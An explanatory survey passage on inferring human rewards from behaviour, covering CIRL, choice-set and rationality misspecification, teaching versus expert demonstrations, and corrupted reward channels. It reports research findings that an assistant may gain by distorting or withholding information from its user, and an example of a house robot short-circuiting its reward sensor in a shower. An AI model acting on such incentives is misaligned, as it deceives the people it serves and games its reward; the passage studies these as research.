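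Emmons and colleagues also find that an assistant with exactly the human's goals may have reason to limit or distort what the human sees. In one example, a user chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a great deal whether a machine is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and only a little about the processor's brand. Both are CPU machines, so her choice reveals only her brand preference. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her. If she simply picks the machine she likes best, the assistant does best by making one of them look like a GPU machine, because her choice then reveals which type she prefers. The incentive disappears if she and the assistant can exchange messages freely, since she can tell it her preference.

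The noisy choice model can give an assistant an incentive to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its exact worth. With β = 1, a user who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0, rarely chooses wrong, and gets about 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual gets about 3.86, because she picks the wrong setting 27 per cent of the time when the better one is worth only 1. An assistant that takes the formula literally would therefore withhold the manual. Real people might not make such errors, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

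### Options she never considered

The robot usually has to guess the human's *choice set*, the options she chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye and she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping on the same shelf. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

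The error can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose a woman dislikes noise and must choose between a corridor with noise level 3 and one with level 4. She takes the quieter one. If β = 1 and each noise level counts as one unit of value, a robot that knows her options and starts undecided will put the probability that she dislikes noise at 73 per cent. Suppose instead that the robot doesn't know about the louder corridor, but knows about a hidden passage with noise level 1 and assumes that she does too. It interprets her choice as level 3 over level 1, and puts the probability that she *likes* noise at 88 per cent.

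Freedman and colleagues measured such errors in four gridworlds, where a simulated human demonstrated a route past lava to a goal. They randomly generated the human's choice set and the set the robot assumed she had, then compared the robot's behaviour with that of a robot that knew her true set. The table gives the average reward lost, so a negative number means the error helped.

| Robot's assumed choice set | Where the best option lies | Average loss |
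|---|---|---|
| Contains only some of her options | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Contains all her options and others | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Partly overlaps with hers | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Contains all her options and others | Only in the robot's assumed set | 0.228 |
| Partly overlaps with hers | Only in the robot's assumed set | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is large because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. The corridor example belongs in that row. The human's choice can be the worst option the robot believes she had, and the robot then updates directly away from the truth.

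The first two rows mirror each other because, when the human would choose the same option from either set, swapping her set with the one the robot assumes turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is exactly zero if this holds for every pair of sets and each pair is as likely as its swap. Real errors probably don't have this symmetry, because people overlook options in systematic ways. In a further test, the simulated human took "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there. She missed a route that avoided the lava, and the robot's misreading of her choice led to a loss of 0.666.

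They advise erring towards a large assumed choice set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. A large set can still mislead the robot, as with the peanut shopper, where the robot goes wrong by including a packet she never noticed. If the human does something outside the assumed set, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

### How much a small error costs

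No model of human behaviour will be exact, and Hong and colleagues prove that even a nearly correct model can lead to a reward that is far from correct. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when the two are the same. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the divergence can be arbitrarily small in every state while the squared error in the inferred reward parameter θ exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two values of θ.

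The proof constructs a human whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. These are a vanishingly small share of the actions she could take, but the robot observes only them, so the difference makes its inference badly wrong. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because she would favour one steering angle while almost never choosing angles close to it.

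Their positive result excludes such people. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in θ, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The data must also be enough to identify θ when the model is right. Under these conditions:

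expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The upper bound on the reward error shrinks in proportion to the human model's average error over the states the human actually visits. The concavity condition doesn't always hold, and the paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates it. But small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward in gridworlds and a lunar landing game, with several simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people.

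An ordinary error in β may have only a mild effect. If left is better by 2 and the woman chooses with β = 0.25, a robot that assumes β = 1 and watches her for long enough will conclude that left is better by 0.5. It underestimates the strength of her preference by a factor of four, but still sends her to the better room.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always yields a wrong reward function. Given enough data, a robot that assumes Boltzmann choice will still find the right optimal policies, but only if the human takes the optimal action more often than any other. The woman with β = 0.25 meets this condition, but someone whose bias usually takes her to the wrong room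 does not. The two results are compatible because an inferred reward can be wrong but still close to the true one.

Systematic biases cause larger errors than a wrong β. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that assuming Boltzmann choice badly harmed inference when the simulated human had a different bias, such as short-sightedness, both in random environments and in a driving simulation. In many cases, the robot did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong parameter.

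These findings give limited assurance that a reward predictor will score unfamiliar situations accurately. Hong and colleagues bound the error in θ, but they can't bound the resulting loss without knowing where the robot will use the reward, because in some environments a small difference in rewards leads to very different behaviour.

### Learning the human model from data

If designers can't write down an accurate model of people, they might learn one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough for this, so researchers collect behaviour in tasks whose rewards they already know. In 2019 Shah and others trained a neural network to predict behaviour from rewards in small gridworlds. They then took new behaviour and searched for the reward that would lead the network to predict it.

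Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a model of behaviour. For each training task, the network receives some trajectories and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. It compresses the trajectories into a code for the task, then uses the code to predict the reward of any state. The labelled states don't have to appear in the trajectories. The network treats actions as signs of a goal without assuming that they are good ways to reach it.

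With unlimited data, the predicted reward provably approaches the average reward that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would infer from the same behaviour. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible network, that the labelled states cover the whole state space, and that behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution.

In simulated robot tasks, the method learned from behaviour that the usual choice model would fail on. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. On the gridworlds that Shah and others used, the method matched or beat theirs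 for all six kinds of imperfect demonstrator, with and without added noise.

The method needs a lot of data for hard tasks. When the demonstrations circled around a wrong position, the object moved 78 per cent of the way to the goal with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 2 per cent with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. On a simpler reaching task, the figure was still 50 per cent with the smaller amount of data. Most failures happened where the labelled states didn't cover the states that the trained policy later explored. In those uncovered states, the network sometimes predicted high rewards that the policy could collect without reaching the goal.

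A simulator supplied the known rewards in these experiments. With people, researchers would have to set tasks with known goals and hope that people behave similarly elsewhere. A volunteer told to fetch a cup may move, hesitate or make mistakes differently from a resident who wants tea, and the guarantee doesn't apply if their behaviour differs.

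## When the human acts in order to teach

So far, the robot has assumed that the woman at the junction turns left because left is better for her. If she knows the robot is learning from her, she may also care about what it will do after seeing her turn. Researchers call behaviour *pedagogic* if the human chooses it partly to teach the robot. In an *expert demonstration*, she maximises her own immediate reward as if no robot were learning.

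### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game about making office supplies. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Every paperclip is worth θ and every staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, and the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

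An expert considers only the value of her own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1 whatever θ is. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are worth the same.

Suppose the robot expects an expert. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. Likewise, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Ninety of either kind would then be worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

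A human who can predict these answers will compare the totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is as good as making two staples when 92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446, and better when θ is higher. By the same calculation, it is better than making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 ≈ 0.554. She therefore makes one of each when θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

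At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. She gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

The robot has no reason to change its answers when it learns that she plays this way. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the best answer. One of each still means that θ averages 0.5. Since neither player can gain by changing policy alone, their policies form an equilibrium. Averaged over all values of θ, the two players earn 69.27, compared with 69 if the human acts as an expert and 69.28 if the robot knows θ from the start. Teaching therefore achieves almost all of the possible gain, though that gain is small in this game.

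Everitt and Hutter claim that a human action is evidence that its trajectory is worth more than the alternatives. When the human acts in order to teach, this holds only if the trajectory includes what the robot does next. In the case of θ = 0.49, the human's two items are worth less to her than two staples would have been, but with the robot's response the total is 51, compared with 46.92 if she had made two staples.

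A predictor that interprets one of each as an expert demonstration will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, when it could be anywhere from 0.446 to 0.554. The error doesn't change what the robot makes in this game, because the correct belief has the same average. But a robot that is certain of θ has no reason to ask the human anything more.

### The theorems behind the game

For games too large to solve by hand, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule for turning θ into an action, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.446". The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ.

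The result matters because cooperative games with private information are usually much harder to solve. Each player may have seen things the other has not, so a solution has to cover every history that either might have observed. In CIRL, the only private information is θ, which the human learns once at the start, so the robot can keep just its belief about θ and discard the record of her past actions.

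Another theorem extends Ramachandran and Amir's result on average reward functions to games in which the human teaches first and the robot then acts alone. In these games, the robot's best policy maximises reward for the average θ under its belief, which justifies using an average of 0.25 in the game above.

To illustrate this theorem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a hypothetical human who makes two staples if θ is below one third, one of each if θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. After seeing two staples, the robot should act as if θ were one sixth. This human is not playing the equilibrium, because at θ = 0.4 she makes one of each and gets a total reward of 51, although making two staples would have given her 55.2.

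"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proves that an expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a robot that expects one. The proof uses the office-supply game as a counterexample, so it shows only that such games exist, and teaching may bring no benefit in others. The paper concludes that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if the robot's algorithm assumes expert demonstrations.

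### Teaching in a gridworld

The best response takes a lot of computation in larger games, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested an approximation in the grid experiment described earlier. Each place on the map has several features, each of which is strong near a certain point and fades with distance. The reward parameter θ gives each feature a weight.

The teaching program that plays the human first calculates which features the robot would see on average from someone with the true θ. It then chooses the path that maximises

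reward along the path − η × (difference between the path's features and that average)²

where η sets how much teaching counts. On a map with two areas of high reward, an expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The teaching program visits both areas, and the robot's estimate is much closer to the true reward function.

The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. The robot had lower regret after the teaching demonstrations in both cases. Two direct measures of the error in the inferred reward were also lower after teaching, by a larger margin with 3 features than with 10.

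Regret here measures only how well the robot acts after the demonstration, so it leaves out any reward the teacher gave up during it. The teacher also knew exactly how the robot would learn, which no ordinary user does. Still, the robot learned more from a human who was teaching, even though its algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes the human is a noisy expert.

### Teaching while working together

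In the games so far, the human finishes before the robot starts. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies games in which both act at every step. These are hard to solve because the coordinator must consider every possible rule for the human. With three possible actions and six possible values of θ, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules, and the coordinator must pair each one with each of the robot's actions.

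Their algorithm avoids this search by using the fact that the human knows θ. For any plan the robot might follow, it calculates the value of each of her actions and works out which one she would take, so it has to search only over the robot's actions. In a cooking game with three recipes, finding the best policy took 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 seconds for the standard method. The standard method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds. The algorithm also works for imperfect humans, including Boltzmann choosers, as long as their choices depend on the values of their actions.

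At each step of the cooking game, the human and the robot can each add one ingredient or wait. They receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise, but she can't tell the robot which dish that is. In one version, a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, while soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes.

Under plain IRL, the human cooks as though she were alone. She may start soup with any of the three ingredients, and a sandwich with meat or bread. Suppose the robot considers both dishes equally likely and sees her add bread first. She would do this one time in three if she wanted soup and one time in two if she wanted a sandwich, so the probability the robot gives to the sandwich rises only from 50 to 60 per cent.

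In the optimal CIRL solution, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste a step if she were cooking alone, so all of its value comes from the robot's response. The robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would otherwise have added tomatoes. A predictor that models her as an efficient solo cook can't make this inference, since it assigns waiting zero probability for both dishes.

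With three ingredients and different numbers of recipes, the CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. The human in the CIRL pair knew the robot's policy and always chose the best action.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already replaced the perfect chooser with a model from cognitive science. Research on how people teach suggests that a teacher picks examples according to what the learner will conclude from them, with some error. In the cooking setting, this gives a modified form of the choice model:

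P(a | s, b, θ) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, b, a; θ))

The new term b is the robot's belief about θ. It affects the value Q because the human's action changes that belief, and the robot's later actions depend on it. The human informs the robot only to the extent that a better-informed robot will help her more, whereas a teacher in the cognitive model has a separate wish to inform.

The robot updates its belief with the same formula, so the reasoning is circular, as in any CIRL game. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step to find a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretation are consistent. They call a robot that interprets actions this way *pragmatic*, like a listener who considers why a speaker chose certain words. A *literal* robot assumes that the human is not trying to teach.

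In one example, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits at a point where someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. The pragmatic robot infers from this that she wants soup, while the literal robot sees the same actions and helps make the wrong dish.

They also compared the two approaches with four recipes and several levels of noise:

| Simulated human | Success under plain IRL | Success with a teaching human and a pragmatic robot |
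|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect choice | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human's choices are so noisy that neither approach works well. In every row, the simulated human behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts. She also knows the robot's current beliefs, or can work them out from its behaviour. The results therefore show how much people who fit the model could gain by teaching the robot.

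### How people teach

Two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* tested whether people behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. In the first, 59 participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. The researchers counted how often participants chose a route that pointed clearly to their goal before they reached it. Those teaching did so in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it.

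The second experiment used coloured tiles that were either safe or carried a two-point penalty for stepping on them. Participants who were teaching knew that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid. They visited a greater variety of safe colours than participants who were not teaching, and they revisited tiles more often (1.38 times on average, against 0.10). A standard IRL algorithm inferred the tile values more accurately from the teaching paths, just as the robot in the gridworld learned more from the teaching program.

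The two groups in the tile experiment won about the same number of points, since walking back and forth over safe tiles didn't lose any. The experiment is good evidence that people teach when teaching doesn't reduce their reward. It doesn't show whether they would give up some reward to teach, as the human at θ = 0.49 does.

The participants in both earlier experiments were teaching other people, but Malik and colleagues studied people working with robots. In their pilot study, 12 participants cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and the other with IRL. The researchers told participants that the CIRL robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it, and that the IRL robot was an "observer". The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but with five, teams with the CIRL robot succeeded significantly more often. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL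 robot.

Many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots. One said she chose her ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people may teach even when they know the robot doesn't expect it. But the group was small, mostly young men with technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two steps. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and point out that teaching may be harder in longer tasks.

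People may also try to teach a robot that isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot followed a script, but its gaze and responses made it look as though it was adapting. The participants changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it. Whether someone teaches thus seems to depend on what she thinks the robot is learning, and she may be wrong. To interpret her actions, a predictor therefore has to account for what she believes about the robot.

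### Should the robot expect a lesson?

A designer who doesn't know whether a user is teaching must choose between a literal and a pragmatic robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses an example about walking on grass to compare the errors each robot can make. The robot knows that pavement is always fine and has to infer whether grass is too. If grass is fine, a human who isn't teaching chooses between grass and pavement at random, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed.

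Suppose the robot thinks grass is equally likely to be forbidden or fine, and the human walks on the pavement. A literal robot then assigns a probability of two thirds to grass being forbidden, while a pragmatic robot is certain of it. If the human is teaching, the pragmatic robot is right and the literal one is merely too cautious. If she isn't teaching and grass is fine, she will take the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then be wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

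They prove that this asymmetry holds for any game in which the two players share a payoff. Let H₀ be a literal human and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. Let H₁ be a human who does at least as well as H₀ when paired with R₀, and let R₁ be the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each step follows from a definition. R₁ is the best robot for H₁, H₁ is at least as good as H₀ for R₀, and R₀ is the best robot for H₀. So a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. In the office-supply game, the robot gives the same answers whether or not it expects teaching, so the first two payoffs are both 69.27 and the last two are both 69.

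Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the human data from the tile experiment, where each robot had to identify the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the pragmatic robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching, with settings chosen to match the data.

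A possible explanation is that some of the people asked to teach didn't do so consistently. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy barely changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

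A better model of human behaviour wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's actions much better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot inferred the rewards no more accurately when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict actions better and still lead to worse inferences. In their example, one goal is twice as common as the other in the data, but the robot's prior treats them as equally likely. A model that reproduces the behaviour under each goal exactly then gives worse inferences than one whose errors happen to offset the error in the prior. With the right prior, the accurate model would have done equally well, so the example does not count against accurate models in general.

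The simulations by Malik and colleagues also suggest that the human's behaviour matters more than the robot's expectations. They paired different humans and robots in a cooking game with four recipes. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish when the human chose perfectly.

| Robot | Human who teaches | Human who acts as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic, expects perfect choice | 100% | 74% |
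| Pragmatic, expects noisy choice | 100% | 69% |
| Literal, expects perfect choice | 100% | 70% |
| Literal, expects noisy choice | 75% | 67% |

Every robot got better results when the human taught. Accounting for teaching made a clear difference only for robots that also accounted for noise, and only when the human was actually teaching.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They show that a literal robot can leave the human unable to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to build either an L or one other shape. Two blocks are already stacked, and it is the human's turn. She can put her block on top or at the side if she wants an L, but only at the side if she wants the other shape.

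Suppose she chooses perfectly, wants the other shape and puts her block at the side. The literal robot reasons that someone who wanted an L would do the same half the time, so its odds for the other shape only double. If it started by giving that shape a 30 per cent probability, it now gives it 46 per cent and still builds the L. It would also build the L if she put her block on top, so she can't get the shape she wants, and being more rational wouldn't help her.

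A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants an L to put her block on top, because that move can only mean an L, so it interprets a block at the side as a request for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. But a person can use that control only if she knows how the robot will interpret her moves. If she wants an L and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot, she will push the robot towards the wrong shape.

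### Agreeing on a code

The optimal pair of policies assumes that the human and the robot have already agreed on what each action means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction finds the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, but nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan. They acknowledge this assumption and leave it to future work to explain how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

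Several codes may work equally well. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious code matches the colours, but the reverse code is also an equilibrium. If she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants that object, and the robot should then fetch it.

The office-supply game also has a reverse code, in which the robot responds to two staples by making 90 paperclips and to two paperclips by making 90 staples. A human who strongly prefers paperclips should then make two staples, because two items matter little compared with 90. The robot's responses are correct given this behavior, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The pair's average reward is 68.28, only about 1 less than with the obvious code. Under the reverse code, making two staples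 gives the robot evidence that the human values 90 paperclips more than 90 staples.

The human and the robot do much worse using different codes than sharing the reverse one. If the human follows the obvious code and the robot follows the reverse one, they earn about 24.8 on average. If the robot ignored her and always made 50 of each, they would earn 51.5. A predictor that assumes the wrong code can therefore do worse by learning from her actions than by ignoring them.

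People often settle on the most obvious code without discussing it, and Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to account for this. One way is to start from the literal interpretation, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do. They begin with a human who acts as if she were alone, then calculate how a literal robot would respond to her, how a teacher would use that response, and how a pragmatic robot should interpret the teacher. They prove that this sequence reaches an optimal equilibrium in games where each goal can be matched with its own action. In the office-supply game, starting from an expert also leads to the obvious code, because an expert who prefers staples makes staples.

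Actions that have a practical meaning of their own may also depend less on prior agreement. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) found in *Show or Tell?* that, in a teaching game, differences between what the teacher and the learner could perceive harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration. But demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

A robot could also adapt to its partner's habits. *CooT* (2025) presents an agent that adjusts to unfamiliar partners as they play. In a study based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. Half of them preferred the adaptive agent to the other three, and many noticed that it coordinated better as the rounds went on. The study tested how well the agent coordinated with people, and the agent did not have to infer an unknown reward.

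*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) avoids the need for a code by having the robot commit to a policy at the start of each episode. In one example, the robot decides which doors to unlock in a maze, and the human then walks to a goal that only she knows. She sees the robot's policy before she acts and can't change it until the episode ends, so she has no reason to teach during the episode. The robot can therefore interpret her route as a good response to the maze it has created. It can learn more about the reward by changing the maze between episodes than by watching her in a single maze. This approach assumes that she knows and understands the robot's policy, rather than that the two have agreed on a code.

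## How evidence from actions reaches situations nobody has visited

When the woman at the junction turns left, the robot learns something about the reward of a kitchen that neither of them is in. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) calls reward data *decoupled* if the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another, a definition that also covers other kinds of reward data. In the paper's model, an agent in state s receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂ₛ(s′)⟩, where s′ is a state picked at random and R̂ₛ(s′) is its reward as observed from s. The second entry is blank if the agent can't observe that reward from s. The hat marks the reward as observed, which may differ from the true reward.

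Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which an agent observes only the reward of the state it is in. A robot in the kitchen learns the kitchen's reward and has to go to the workshop to learn the workshop's. In CIRL, the robot observes a human's choice instead of a reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that this choice gives more information about the relative value of the states she can reach than about the state she is in.

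CIRL fits the definition only loosely, because a human action gives the agent a comparison between trajectories rather than a number for one state. The 2017 paper works out informally which rewards a CIRL agent can observe from which states, and lists a general method for working this out as an open question.

### The direct route and the route through θ

A human's action can directly inform the robot about future rewards, because she chooses it by comparing the trajectories that each option opens up. If rewards depend only on the state, the present state's reward is the same for every action, so it cancels in the comparison. Which way she turns at a junction is therefore no direct evidence of the reward for being at the junction, unless she could stay there or return. If she sits in the kitchen all afternoon, for example, she is choosing more time there over the other places she could have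 gone.

A person's actions give direct evidence about the value of whole trajectories. If she turns left toward the kitchen and the route passes a noisy generator, the turn suggests that she wants to reach the kitchen more than she wants to avoid the noise. A robot that gave equal credit to every place on the route would wrongly conclude that she likes being near the generator.

Her turn gives no direct evidence about a room that neither turn leads to, but it can give indirect evidence through the reward parameter θ. Suppose there is a pantry on another floor. Under hypothesis K, she wants food, so the kitchen and the pantry are each worth 2 to her and the workshop is worth 0. Under W, she wants tools and the values are reversed. With β = 1, a left turn raises the robot's belief in K from 0.5 to 0.88, which raises the expected value of both the kitchen and the pantry from 1 to 1.76. If the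 robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the two rooms satisfy the same want, and otherwise knows nothing about the pantry, the pantry's expected value rises to 1.38. If it assumes that her preferences for different rooms are independent, the pantry's expected value stays at 1.

An action can also change the robot's reward estimates for past and imagined trips, because it changes what the robot believes about θ. Suppose the robot drove her to the workshop last week. The robot never observed the reward for that trip but estimated it at 1. Since θ is the same throughout a CIRL game, today's left turn lowers that estimate to 0.24. It also changes the robot's estimate for an imagined trip to a workshop that hasn't been built.

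When a human acts, the robot updates its belief about the reward parameter θ, and that belief applies equally to past and future situations and to ones that will never occur. Everitt and Hutter write that a human action "primarily" gives information about potential future situations. This is right about what the human compares, since she can choose only among trajectories that are still open, but it is wrong, or at least too narrow, as an account of what the predictor learns. Any other data that bear on θ, including judgements about past events, apply just as widely.

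The features the designer uses to describe the world determine how far the indirect route extends. If "contains food" is a feature, one choice by the human affects the robot's reward estimate for every place with food. If the designer left out "food past its date", the robot will overrate a pantry full of spoiled food, and the human's choices between workshops and kitchens with fresh food won't correct the mistake.

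### Evidence left behind by past actions

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use the indirect route without watching the human act. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The robot sees that the vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Most careless paths would have broken it, so she probably cares about it.

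The robot doesn't know what Alice did, so it sums over every past that could have led to the present state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past trajectory ending in s₀ | θ)

Maximum causal entropy, a noisy choice model of the kind described earlier, gives the probability of each past trajectory. The algorithm searches for the θ that makes the present state most likely, then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified.

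Suppose Alice can walk through the vase or around it, and the two routes are otherwise equal. If she cares about the vase, breaking it lowers her reward by 2. With β = 1, she goes around it 88 per cent of the time if she cares and half the time if she doesn't. Each trip around the vase therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 1.76, so five trips multiply them by about 17.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small gridworlds, where it avoided the vase. In a room with apple trees and a basket holding two apples, it inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked them even though the specified reward was zero. In another room, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train kept running and gave it the remaining battery when necessary. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because that would explain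 the missing battery almost as well. A simpler robot, which penalised any change to the room's features, immediately broke a moving train to keep it in the same place.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's known starting point and her goal. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing and walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered some journeys that went past the vase. The robot can therefore learn about a future situation from a human's past actions only if the human had some chance of bringing that situation about.

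The robot also needs a roughly accurate estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it will treat an intact vase as stronger evidence of care, but it will also treat two apples in a basket as evidence that she hardly wants apples. Some things people value do not result from their actions at all. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it.

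These gridworlds used hand-coded features and gave the robot an exact model of how the world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned components, including one that simulates human actions backwards in time. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single state produced by someone performing it optimally.

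### Why corrupt observations can defeat any learner

Evidence about unvisited situations matters more when some of the data are wrong. In a 2017 example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. An ordinary reinforcement learner can observe the shower's reward only while in the shower, so it never gets evidence against that reading. In a small grid where one tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, a standard learning algorithm ended up on that tile almost all the time. With one good tile available, it collected an average observed reward of 0.92 per step and a true reward of less than 0.01.

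Under their "no free lunch" theorem, if there is no limit on how observations can be wrong, every policy's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half that of the worst policy. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted this theorem to human behaviour.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a state with true reward r in one world has true reward 1 − r in the other. The errors in the mirror world make the agent observe the same rewards in both. It therefore behaves the same way in both, so the more true reward it earns in one world, the less it earns in the other. Suppose two rooms have true rewards of 1 and 0. An agent that always stays in the better room has no regret, but the same behaviour gives it the maximum regret in the mirror world. An agent that divides its time equally between the rooms has half the maximum regret in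 each world, and no policy can guarantee less.

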